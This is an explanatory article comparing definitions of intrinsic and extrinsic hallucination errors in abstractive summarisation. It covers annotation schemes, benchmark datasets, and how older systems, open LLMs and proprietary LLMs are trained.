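# Intrinsic and extrinsic errors in abstractive summarisation, and how they differ between proprietary LLMs, open LLMs and older systems

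## Summaries, their sources and three families of summariser

In automatic summarisation, a computer program turns a document, called the source, into a shorter text that keeps its main information. Most people who read a summary have not read the source, so they cannot notice where the two differ. A summary can misrepresent something in the source, which researchers call an intrinsic error, or add something the source does not support, which they call an extrinsic error. Both became a practical problem once programs began to write new sentences instead of copying sentences from the source.

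### Copying and rewriting

*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes two broad approaches to summarisation. Extractive methods build a summary entirely from passages of the source, usually whole sentences. Abstractive methods can produce words and phrases that do not occur in the source, as people do when they write an abstract. Extraction is easier because copied sentences stay grammatical and usually accurate, although a copied "she" can seem to refer to the wrong person if the preceding sentence is left out. Only abstraction allows paraphrase, generalisation and the use of background knowledge.

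But each new word can introduce an error. In one of See and colleagues' examples, CNN reported that the administration of Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidential election, was confident it could "thwart criminals". A basic abstractive system wrote that the administration was confident it could destabilise Nigeria's economy. The rare word "thwart" probably caused the error, because the system often replaced uncommon words with more common ones, and here the rest of the phrase followed from the substitute.

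A summary can combine words from the article in a way that introduces an error. A second system, which could copy words directly, wrote that Buhari planned to fight corruption in the northeast of the country. In the article, he plans to fight corruption in Nigeria generally and to curb violence in the northeast. See and colleagues describe this summary as accurate, but it isn't quite, and errors of this kind are easy to miss.

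Abstraction is also a matter of degree. The final version of the copying system reproduced whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for human-written summaries of the same articles. Researchers usually measure abstraction by the share of a summary's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that never occur in the source. A larger share means a more abstractive summary.

### Faithfulness and factuality

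Take this invented news item as the source:

> The Lantern Museum in Oslo will close on Monday for roof repairs. A storm damaged the roof in March. The director, Anna Berg, said the work would take six months. The city council will pay for it. The museum's café will stay open.

Suppose that the item is accurate, and that four systems each produce one sentence about it.

| Summary sentence | Does the source support it? | Is it true? |
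| --- | --- | --- |
| A museum in Oslo will close on Monday so that workers can mend its storm-damaged roof. | Yes | Yes |
| Anna Berg will pay for the roof repairs. | No, the city council will pay | No |
| The museum is in Oslo, the capital of Sweden. | No, the source names no country | No |
| The museum is in Oslo, the capital of Norway. | No, the source names no country | Yes |

Faithfulness means that the source supports everything in a summary, while factuality means that a statement is true of the world, whatever the source contains. An annotator needs only the news item to fill in the middle column of the table, but needs outside knowledge to fill in the last. The sentence about Norway is factual but unfaithful. If the newspaper had the day wrong and the museum closes on Tuesday, the first sentence in the table would be false but still faithful.

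A summary can be supported by its source without using the same words. "Mend" does not appear in the news item, but nobody would object to it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) accept paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. They call any other content a hallucination, even if it is true.

Maynez and colleagues label information a hallucination even when it is correct, if the article doesn't support it, but they argue that such additions are acceptable if they are true and make the summary better. They concede that the field has no consensus on this. One of their examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's own summary and one system's summary both correctly add "2016". The same system's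 summary also wrongly names the candidate as "Zac Goldwin", so anyone who accepts true additions has to check each one against outside sources. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) applied the stricter rule that a summary should contain no information absent from the input. The two rules can give quite different error counts on the same summaries.

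Confusingly, Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, use "factuality" to mean support by the source document, which is faithfulness in the sense above. They also note that researchers have no standard rule on whether inferences and world knowledge are acceptable in a summary, so the answer depends on each dataset's annotators.

Annotators disagree over such cases, so studies report inter-annotator agreement, which is how consistently people working independently give the same labels to the same summaries. The usual measures, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, correct for chance agreement. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

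### CNN/DailyMail and XSum

For years, abstractive systems learned from many thousands of articles, each paired with a human-written summary called the reference summary. Researchers train systems to reproduce the reference summary and score their output by how closely it matches. Most of the early work on unfaithful summaries used two collections of news articles.

CNN/DailyMail began as a reading test for machines. Both news sites print a few bullet points with each article. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) blanked out one name at a time in these bullets and had systems fill the gap from the article. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) then put each article's bullets back in their original order and treated them as the sentences of one summary.

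Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced XSum, short for "extreme summarization", in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* because they wanted a dataset on which copying would fail. They collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each opens with an introductory sentence, typically written by the article's author. XSum uses that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. One reference includes the words "A man and a child have been killed", while the rest of the article mentions a middle-aged man and a young girl.

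Narayan and colleagues compared the collections, keeping CNN and the Daily Mail apart:

| | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article-summary pairs | 92,579 | 219,506 | 226,711 |
| Average article length (words) | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average summary length (words) | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Average sentences per summary | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Summary words absent from the article | 17% | 17% | 36% |
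| Two-word runs absent from the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| Four-word runs absent from the article | 80% | 80% | 98% |

The CNN and Daily Mail references stay fairly close to the article's wording, although Hermann and colleagues stress that the bullets do not simply copy sentences, and the table supports this. A program that only copies an article's opening sentences still does fairly well. It gets 29 on CNN and 41 on the Daily Mail on ROUGE-1, a score out of 100 for the words a summary shares with the reference. On XSum, copying the first remaining sentence gets 16. *To Point or Not to Point* (2021) accordingly describes CNN/DailyMail as biased towards extraction and XSum as biased towards abstraction.

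In XSum, the museum story's first sentence would become the reference summary and the other four would become the source, which wouldn't mention Oslo, Monday or the closure. Journalists have little reason to repeat a fact they have just put in the opening line, so XSum references often include true information that their source documents lack, and systems learn from those references.

### How each family learns to summarise

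Large language models (LLMs) have since taken over much of this work. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of summaries from nine models, groups the models into non-LLMs, open-source LLMs and proprietary LLMs. This scheme separates older systems from LLMs by training, and open LLMs from proprietary ones by access alone.

An older system learns to summarise from article-summary pairs. The pointer-generator network of See and colleagues, the copying system in the Buhari example, is a simple case. During training the network reads an article together with the reference summary up to some point, and gives every candidate for the next word a probability. If $w^*_t$ is the word that actually stands at position $t$ in the reference, the loss at that position is

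$$-\log P(w^*_t)$$

and training adjusts the network to make the average loss over the summary as small as possible. In plain terms, it makes the reference's next word more probable. As Maynez and colleagues point out, this does not necessarily reward faithfulness: the formula has no term for whether the article supports the word.

What is special about the network is where its words can come from:

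$$P(w) = p_{gen}\,P_{vocab}(w) + (1 - p_{gen})\,A(w)$$

$P_{vocab}$ is a probability distribution over a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 words. The network's attention is a set of weights over the words of the article, and $A(w)$ is the share of that weight on occurrences of $w$. At each step the network computes $p_{gen}$, a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 favours generating a word from the vocabulary, and a value near 0 favours copying one from the article. Copying let the network handle names missing from its vocabulary, such as Buhari's.

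The pointer-generator network was trained from scratch, but BART, probably the most familiar of the older systems, was first pretrained on general text. *BART* (2019) describes taking 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text, masking 30% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each document, shuffling its sentences, and training the model to restore the original. The model was then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the pairs in CNN/DailyMail or XSum. Older systems can therefore share general pretraining with LLMs, but they differ in the last stage of training, in which they learn one task from one collection of references. Maynez and colleagues fine-tuned an early GPT model on XSum in the same way, so it belongs with the older systems despite its name.

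Flan-T5-large is a borderline case between LLMs and non-LLMs. According to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023), Google tuned the Flan-T5 models on instructions for 1,836 tasks, and LLMs are trained in the same way. Lee and colleagues nevertheless count it as a non-LLM. It has only 780 million parameters, and they used versions trained further on summarisation data, one for ordinary text and one for dialogue.

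LLMs learn to summarise through a longer process. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the resulting base model completes text and does not follow instructions, so if it is given an article, it may well continue the article. Instruction tuning comes next. For InstructGPT, an early example, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write example answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked competing outputs for another 33,000 prompts, and a separate "reward model" learned to predict their preferences. Finally, the team trained the LLM to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes instruction tuning as now standard practice.

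Summarisation made up only 4.2% of the requests in InstructGPT's ranking data, which also included stories, questions, brainstorming and chat. No single set of reference summaries therefore determines what the summaries of an LLM of this kind look like. To get a summary, the user gives the model the article and an instruction to summarise it. The difference from older systems is one of emphasis, since an LLM's training data may also include article-summary pairs.

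The open LLMs in Lee and colleagues' benchmark are Phi-2, Llama2-13B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The proprietary ones are GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1. All seven date from early 2024 or before. A current open example is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

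"Open" here means that a model's weights, or parameters, are public. These are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* calls such releases "open-weight". Anyone with enough computing power can run and alter these models. The leading American developers keep their weights private, as Krywko (2026) notes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, and outsiders can use those models only through the developer's service. Whether weights are public does not determine how a model summarises. BART and Flan-T5 can also be downloaded, and Lee and colleagues got them from the same site as their open LLMs. Proprietary and open LLMs also differ in size, training data and age, so if proprietary LLMs make fewer errors in some comparison, the secrecy of their weights does not explain it.

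## What makes an error intrinsic or extrinsic

Researchers use two tests to decide whether an unfaithful statement is an intrinsic or an extrinsic error. Under the origin test, an error is intrinsic if the wrong words came from the source and extrinsic if they came from outside it. Under the contradiction test, it is intrinsic if the source contradicts the claim and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Many papers treat the two as one test, and they agree on many errors. But they give opposite labels to some common errors, so a study's figures for the two classes are hard to interpret without knowing which test its annotators applied.

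### Where the wrong words came from

Maynez and colleagues classify errors by where their content comes from. Their annotators marked every span (run of consecutive words) in a summary that the article did not support, and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic error combines terms or concepts from the article into something the article does not support. An extrinsic error adds material that the article does not contain.

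Both kinds of error appear in summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith. One system began its summary with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan, as Goldsmith's likely rival, and the mayor of London. The pointer-generator network called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because the article mentions no Nigel. The network also called him the leader of UKIP, which the article mentions, and presumably took the first name from the party's actual leader at the time, Nigel Farage. The year "2016" is correct, but it is also extrinsic because it does not appear in the article.

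This test is appealing because the labels might point to different faults in the system. Maynez and colleagues conjecture that a system makes intrinsic errors when it represents the article poorly and so mixes up its contents. They suspect that it makes extrinsic errors when it takes too little account of the article as it generates each word, and so behaves like a language model writing freely.

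Applying the test takes judgement, because annotators must decide how broadly to interpret the article's concepts. The word "former" does not occur in the extracts of the article that Maynez and colleagues print, where Boris Johnson is the "current mayor". Under a strict check on words, "former" would count as an addition from outside the article, and the error about Khan would be extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues avoid this because they look for terms *or concepts* from the article, and the article contains the concept of a London mayor.

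### Whether the source contradicts the claim

The survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) defines the classes differently. An intrinsic error is a fact that the source contradicts, and an extrinsic error is a fact that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The survey presents these as the categories of Maynez and colleagues, without noting that the definitions have changed.

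Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, give the same definitions and also cite Maynez and colleagues for them. This version became standard, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025).

The contradiction test is easy to state in logical notation. Let $D$ be the source document and $c$ a claim in the summary:

- $D \models c$ (the source supports the claim): faithful
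- $D \models \neg c$ (the source contradicts the claim): intrinsic error
- neither of these: extrinsic error

If the source is consistent, every claim falls into exactly one of the three groups, and where its words come from doesn't affect which one. Here, the source "supports" a claim if an ordinary reader would infer the claim from it, even if it doesn't strictly prove the claim.

Ji and colleagues give the example of an article reporting that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021" and "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019" are both intrinsic errors because they contradict the article. The article also mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, without naming a country. "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine" is extrinsic because the article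 neither supports nor contradicts it.

Real cases are often less clear, including Huang and colleagues' own example. Their source reports that a magnitude-4.8 earthquake struck north of Lucca, with no immediate reports of injuries or damage. The summary describes a powerful earthquake that struck central Italy, killing at least seven people and injuring more than 100. They label "central" intrinsic because it contradicts "north". But "north" gives the earthquake's position relative to Lucca, which is in Tuscany, a region most people would place in central Italy. They label the deaths and injuries extrinsic because the source does not report them, yet a reader could easily take "no immediate reports of injuries" to contradict a hundred injured people. Careful annotators using the same definition could therefore reverse both labels.

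Neither survey applies its own test consistently. Huang and colleagues describe the usual intrinsic error as mixing up two facts, as when "Jenny likes dancing. Bob likes playing football." becomes "Jenny likes playing football". The source doesn't rule out that Jenny likes football too, so the error is extrinsic by their definition, and only the origin test makes it intrinsic. Ji and colleagues, in a passage on future metrics, call a string of words intrinsic if it is wrong or nonsensical and extrinsic if it does not exist in the source, which makes the year "2021" in their Ebola example both.

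### Where the two tests disagree

A table can combine the two tests. In the museum story, Anna Berg is the director and the city council pays for the roof repairs.

| | The source contradicts the claim | The source leaves the claim open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The wrong words come from the source** | "Anna Berg will pay for the roof repairs." Intrinsic by both tests | "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Intrinsic by origin, extrinsic by contradiction |
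| **The wrong words come from outside** | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." Extrinsic by origin, intrinsic by contradiction | "The museum is in Oslo, the capital of Sweden." Extrinsic by both tests |

The statement about Khan was false, since he had never been mayor when the article appeared, but the article does not rule it out. It gives Johnson two terms in office and, at least in the printed extracts, does not mention who came before him. By contrast, the article clearly rules out the claim that uses "rejected", even though the word does not appear in the article.

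Neither of the cells where the tests disagree is rare. A source contradicts a claim mainly when only one answer can be right, as with the year a vaccine was first approved or, usually, where a person was at a given time. If a summary gets such a detail wrong, it contradicts the source, whether the detail came from another sentence or was invented. Most relations allow more than one right answer. For example, "A storm damaged the museum's café" recombines words from the museum story, in which a storm damaged the roof and the café will stay open. The story doesn't imply that the café escaped damage, so it doesn't contradict the claim. A system that mixes up its source will produce many statements like this, and all of them are extrinsic by the contradiction test.

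The choice of test affects how a study divides unfaithful statements into intrinsic and extrinsic errors, but not how many it finds. Suppose a system makes ten errors, with three in the top left cell of the table, four in the top right, one in the bottom left and two in the bottom right. By origin, seven are intrinsic and three extrinsic. By contradiction, four are intrinsic and six extrinsic. The same system could therefore be reported as mostly garbling its sources or mostly making things up, depending on the test.

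### Which test the main annotation schemes apply

Goyal and Durrett explicitly follow Maynez and colleagues. They call an error intrinsic if it misinterprets information in the article, and extrinsic if it introduces information that the article lacks. One of their example articles covers a dispute over Apple's advertising in Australia, and mentions the lawyer Paul Anastassiou and the network operator Telstra. They give "Paul Telstra" as an intrinsic error and an invented press conference as an extrinsic one. This is mainly an origin test, but an error can fit both definitions, as "Rejected by the FDA" does by misinterpreting the article and adding something new.

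The definitions in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) have the same overlap. An intrinsic error misrepresents what is in the source, while an extrinsic error introduces terms or concepts that are not in it. The team hired linguists, lawyers and doctors to check summaries that GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, a larger relative of Flan-T5-large, had written of news articles, legal bills and medical papers. When annotators chose different classes for the same case, the team labelled it "mixed". Some of the mixed cases contained both a misreading of the source and new information.

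The most literal origin test is that of Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023), in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*. For their dataset, DiaSumFact, an error is intrinsic if the wrong span consists of tokens from the source dialogue, and extrinsic if it consists of tokens that the dialogue does not mention. In one dialogue Lucas is waiting at an airport and has phoned to ask about flights. Vanessa's flight has fallen through and she is trying to get another ticket. Zhu and colleagues give these examples of errors:

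- "Lucas is waiting at the train station." Extrinsic, because "train station" is new.
- "Lucas has emailed the airport", followed by what he learned about the flight. Extrinsic, because "emailed" is new.
- "Vanessa is waiting at the airport." Intrinsic, because the words come from the dialogue.

The contradiction test would probably reverse all three labels. Lucas cannot be waiting at the station if he is waiting at the airport, and he got his information by phone. But Vanessa may well be stuck at another airport.

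*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries by ten LLMs annotated by human experts, uses the contradiction test. An error is intrinsic if the passage contradicts all or part of it, regardless of where the words came from. FaithBench's extrinsic class is narrower than anyone else's because it leaves out true additions.

UniSumEval, Lee and colleagues' benchmark, has one extrinsic label, "out-of-article error", and three intrinsic ones. Its definitions do not specify a test for telling the two kinds apart, but its examples largely show which test applies. They concern a passage about the Jefferson Library, a historic building from 1910 that stands inside a park. The intrinsic examples call it the "Jefferson School", place it "beside" the park, and describe it as "a modern structure". The words "school", "beside" and "modern" do not occur in the passage, so a token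 test would make all three errors extrinsic. Lee and colleagues count them as intrinsic because they conflict with the passage. The out-of-article example is a claim that the library was the first to lend books online, which the passage neither supports nor contradicts.

An annotator using UniSumEval could give "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" either of two labels. The out-of-article label fits because the source does not confirm the description, and the entity label fits because it covers names and subjects that a summary misrepresents. The scheme is closest to a contradiction test, though it leaves some room for annotators to differ.

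These differences in definition make it risky to compare the share of extrinsic errors between datasets. If a summary wrongly places Lucas at a train station, the error counts as extrinsic under DiaSumFact's definition but intrinsic under UniSumEval's.

### Additions that are true

The correct "2016" is extrinsic by both tests, because the year comes from outside the article and the article neither confirms nor contradicts it. Researchers disagree about whether it is an error.

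Maynez and colleagues tolerate true additions that improve a summary, because people who write abstracts use their own words and naturally draw on what they already know. For example, a good sports report shows an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience should reflect knowledge of both the subject and the readers. Ji and colleagues agree that such additions can make a text more informative.

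*TRUE* (2022), a study of automatic methods for checking consistency, takes the opposite position and requires a text to be faithful to its source whether or not the text is correct about the world. It argues that judgements about the real world are subjective and depend on a person's knowledge, values and beliefs. Other tasks that test comprehension of a given text are usually just as strict.

Ji and colleagues give two further reasons for caution. Very little unsupported content is acceptable in a summary because its purpose is to represent a document, whereas chatbots get more leeway because they also have to be engaging. Extrinsic statements are also risky, even when correct, because readers cannot verify them from the source. Checking them against outside evidence is slow. Most automatic fact-checkers rely on Wikipedia, which covers only a small part of what is known, and those that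 search the web need a way to identify reliable pages.

The strict rule is still in use. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs an LLM judge to reject any summary sentence that introduces information absent from the source, and to reject a sentence when in doubt. Paraphrases and trivial inferences from the source are acceptable.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both count "2016" as unfaithful. *TRUE* argues from what annotators can judge consistently, which does not show that adding the year harms anyone. The year helps a reader who wants to know about the election, but any addition, even a true one, misleads a reader who wants to know what a contract or a witness statement contains. Neither reader can tell a true addition from a false one without checking, which matters a good deal if most additions are false, as they were in the older systems that Maynez and colleagues studied.

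Some later schemes try to satisfy both sides by labelling true additions separately. Ramprasad and colleagues keep them in the extrinsic class but divide that class into three. Their annotators used Google Search and Wikipedia to decide whether each addition was non-factual, factual, or factual but outdated. Outdated additions were once true, such as a description of a former president as still in office. LLMs can easily make this mistake because their training text ends at some date. Any label that depends on truth can also go out of date after the annotators have finished, which can't happen to a faithfulness label because the source stays the same.

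Bao and colleagues go further and take acceptable additions out of the extrinsic class altogether. Their annotators chose between these labels for unfaithful or doubtful spans:

- *Questionable*: not clearly a hallucination, so that people may reasonably differ.
- *Benign*: clearly a hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome.
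- *Unwanted*: clearly a hallucination and not benign. This group contains the intrinsic errors, and also the extrinsic errors, which must be non-factual.

They argue that users often value the reasoning and knowledge an LLM adds, and that a scheme with only two labels hides real disagreement. Their agreement scores support the second point. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 when they grouped consistent and benign summaries together and compared them with unwanted ones, but fell to 0.58 when they added questionable summaries as a third group. The drop is a reason to record doubtful cases separately, but it also means that counts of them are not very reliable.

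The benign label can also apply to statements that contradict the source. Bao and colleagues imagine a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful. It contradicts the passage, so it looks like an intrinsic error. But if a reader welcomes the correction, the statement is benign, and this scheme counts only unwanted statements as intrinsic errors.

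The next table applies each set of definitions to a contradiction that uses a new word and to a true addition from the museum story. The label for the Ebola example is Ji and colleagues' own, and the other labels are inferences from the definitions.

| Scheme | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." | "The museum is in Oslo, the capital of Norway." |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic | Extrinsic, but acceptable if it improves the summary |
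| Huang and colleagues; Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Goyal and Durrett | Either definition fits | Extrinsic, if the annotator counts it as an error |
| Zhu and colleagues | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Ramprasad and colleagues | Either definition fits | Extrinsic factual |
| Bao and colleagues | Intrinsic | Benign, if a reader would accept it |
| Lee and colleagues | Intrinsic | Out-of-article error (extrinsic) |

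The rules in the right-hand column affect the total number of errors as well as the shares that are intrinsic and extrinsic. If a system often adds correct background, the same summaries will have more extrinsic errors under UniSumEval's rules than under FaithBench's.

### How LLM research changed the terms

All the definitions so far assume a source document. People now ask LLMs many questions without supplying one, so the answers have no source to contradict or go beyond. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, redefined both terms to cover this case. Ziwei Ji, one of its two lead authors, was also the first author of the 2022 survey.

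In HalluLens, output is an intrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the input, meaning the material the user supplies when the model runs. It is an extrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. The aim is to judge a model against information it has had access to, and to treat truth about the world as a separate matter. The examples use the Summer Olympics:

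- A user supplies a document which states that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris. This is intrinsic, although the answer is true.
- With no document, a model answers that the latest Games took place in Cape Town, which has never hosted them. This is extrinsic.
- A model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Games. By late 2024 the answer is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so it is not a hallucination at all.

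For summarisation, this change greatly widens the intrinsic class. Bang and colleagues count summary statements that "either contradict or do not exist in" the source as intrinsic hallucinations, so both classes of summary error can end up as intrinsic. For example, "The museum is in Oslo, the capital of Norway" becomes intrinsic because the input does not support it but the training data surely do. In every scheme in the table above, it is either extrinsic or benign.

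The new definitions also overlap. Bang and colleagues add that the input can neither support nor refute an extrinsic hallucination. "Oslo, the capital of Sweden" is extrinsic because it conflicts with the training data and the museum story neither supports nor refutes it. It is also intrinsic, because the story does not support it. This overlap matters to anyone who uses the definitions to label summaries, though it may not matter much in Bang and colleagues' benchmark, where the new extrinsic tasks supply no document to summarise.

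Others already use the terms this way. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes extrinsic hallucinations as gaps in a model's knowledge and intrinsic ones as conflicts with the input. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures of an LLM's uncertainty can reveal its hallucinations. For intrinsic hallucinations they used RAGTruth, a dataset of LLM responses, including summaries, in which annotators marked spans that the source contradicts or does not support. They treat all these spans as intrinsic, including those the source merely does not support. For extrinsic hallucinations they used HalluLens questions that come with no document. They warn that comparing results across such benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods".

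*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey that appeared some months after HalluLens, still uses the older contradiction test and notes that extrinsic content is often accurate. *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026) instead defines intrinsic hallucinations as those that come from a mismatch between what the model has learned and the facts, and extrinsic ones as those that arise when the model lacks access to outside sources it needs. This nearly reverses the HalluLens definitions, under which a model makes an extrinsic error when it fails to reproduce what it learned in training.

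The definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic errors were still unsettled in October 2026. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that different parts of the literature use the two terms differently, but they do not try to settle the matter. For their own experiments on answering questions from a source, they define an intrinsic hallucination as an error of interpretation or reasoning, and an extrinsic one as an addition that a reader cannot infer from the source. These definitions are closer to those of Maynez and colleagues than to those of HalluLens. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), from the same month, finds no agreed definition of hallucination itself. It reports that the share of papers that define the word has fallen steadily since 2021, and that most papers on the subject measure a single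 error rate without separating types.

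## Errors in entities, relations and whole sentences

Most annotation schemes also label which part of a summary sentence is wrong, because the labels intrinsic and extrinsic do not show this. A wrong name and a wrong verb can both be intrinsic errors, but software that compares names with the source will find only the wrong name. The schemes define terms such as "entity error" differently, so one scheme's entity error can be another's relation error.

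### The parts of a statement

"A storm damaged the roof in March", from the museum story, has two participants, a relation between them and a circumstance. In a notation like that of logic:

$$\text{damaged}(\text{storm}, \text{roof};\ \text{March})$$

A summary can replace any of these four items with a wrong one. If it has several statements, a pronoun can also refer to the wrong person, or a word such as "because" can connect statements that the source does not connect.

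Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, turned this kind of analysis into an annotation scheme. They drew on frame semantics, a linguistic theory that describes an event as a predicate (usually a verb) with its participants and circumstances, and on discourse analysis, which studies how statements connect. Annotators then used the scheme on 2,250 summaries by older systems, which form the FRANK benchmark. It has seven types at three levels, shown here with invented errors about the museum:

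| Level | Type | What is wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic frame | Predicate error | The relation | A storm destroyed the museum's roof in March. |
| Semantic frame | Entity error | A main participant, or a description of one | A flood damaged the museum's roof in March. |
| Semantic frame | Circumstance error | The time, place, manner or similar detail | A storm damaged the museum's roof in May. |
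| Discourse | Coreference error | A pronoun or other reference | The city council will pay for the repairs. She said they would take six months. |
| Discourse | Discourse link error | The order of events, or the connection between statements | The café will stay open because the city council will pay for the repairs. |
| Content verifiability | Out-of-article error | The source lacks the information | The museum has 90,000 visitors a year. |
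| Content verifiability | Grammatical error | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | The roof Monday council have closing. |

Annotators first judged whether each sentence was factual and, if it wasn't, chose one or more error types. The scheme covers errors in news summaries well, since only about 1% of them fell under "other".

But the list mixes labels for which part of a statement is wrong, such as "entity error", with labels for how the content relates to the source, such as "out-of-article error". The sentence about the flood fits both labels, because the participant is wrong and the museum story mentions no flood.

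Pagnoni and colleagues equate out-of-article errors with the extrinsic errors of Maynez and colleagues, but other error types in their scheme can also be extrinsic. Their example of a predicate error, which Ji and colleagues later used, is "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019". This error is extrinsic by the origin test.

### Two labels for each error

Goyal and Durrett avoid this overlap by giving most errors two labels, one for the faulty part and one for intrinsic or extrinsic. They distinguish these parts:

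- *Entity-related*: names, quantities, dates and the like. "Paul Telstra" is an intrinsic example.
- *Event-related*: false claims about what happened, including claims with the wrong participant. The invented press conference is an extrinsic example.
- *Noun-phrase-related*: errors in other noun phrases, usually a wrong or invented modifier. If a summary of the museum story mentioned the museum's "wooden roof", this would be an extrinsic example.

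A fourth group, "other", holds ungrammatical, repetitive or badly garbled text, which they do not divide into intrinsic and extrinsic.

Another of Goyal and Durrett's examples would be classified differently in FRANK, the typology of Pagnoni and colleagues. In the article, the lawyer Paul Anastassiou said that Apple had never claimed the iPad would work fully on Telstra's network. In the faulty summary, it is the lawyer who never claimed this. The verb is right and the lawyer appears in the article, but he is the wrong subject. Goyal and Durrett call this an intrinsic event-related error. By FRANK's definitions it is an entity error, which covers wrong subjects as well as participants in swapped roles.

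Lux, Sappelli and Larson (2020), in *Truth or Error?*, had already used two labels per error, but for a different purpose. Six news experts sorted 393 summary sentences into piles of similar errors. Some piles were based on what the system had done with the article's words and others on the effect on a reader, so the team gave each error a label for both. The first label records whether the system omitted necessary words, combined words wrongly, fabricated something or failed to rewrite a passage. The second records whether the sentence is malformed or misleading. Misleading sentences are divided into those that contradict the article, those that merely do not follow from it, and those that change what a reader would take from the article beyond its literal meaning.

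This arrangement has an advantage over later schemes because it records an error's origin separately from whether the article contradicts it, so annotators do not have to choose between the two tests. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" would be labelled a wrong combination that does not follow from the article. However, neither label identifies the faulty part of the statement. Goyal and Durrett preferred labels tied to grammatical role because they thought these would be more useful for improving systems.

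Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, tried to make the existing labels comparable. They merged nine annotated datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and converted the detailed labels of four of them into six classes. An error is intrinsic or extrinsic, and it lies in one of these places:

- a *noun phrase*, meaning words that serve as a subject, an object or the object of a preposition
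- a *predicate*, meaning the main verb or closely related words such as adverbs
- an *entire sentence*, if the original annotators marked all of it as wrong

The dataset of Maynez and colleagues marks error spans but does not sort them into finer types, so software labelled spans containing a predicate as predicate errors and all others as noun-phrase errors. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" would therefore count as an intrinsic noun-phrase error. The label depends on how much text an annotator marked. In "Anna Berg will pay for the roof repairs", marking only the name gives a noun-phrase error, while marking "Anna Berg will pay" gives a predicate error.

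FRANK's labels apply to whole sentences, so Tang and colleagues used fixed rules for them:

- Entity and out-of-article errors become extrinsic noun-phrase errors.
- Predicate and grammatical errors become extrinsic predicate errors.
- Circumstance and coreference errors become intrinsic noun-phrase errors.
- All remaining errors become intrinsic predicate errors.

In FRANK's example of an entity error, a summary states that the FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. Under the conversion rules, this error counts as extrinsic, but the article mentions a COVID-19 vaccine and reports that it is unlikely to be ready that year, so the error is intrinsic by both tests. Tang and colleagues inspected 30 faulty summaries from each of three datasets and judged the conversion more than 90% accurate, but found it least accurate for FRANK. They acknowledge that FRANK's entity errors can be intrinsic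 or extrinsic, and that its out-of-article errors can occur in a noun phrase or a predicate.

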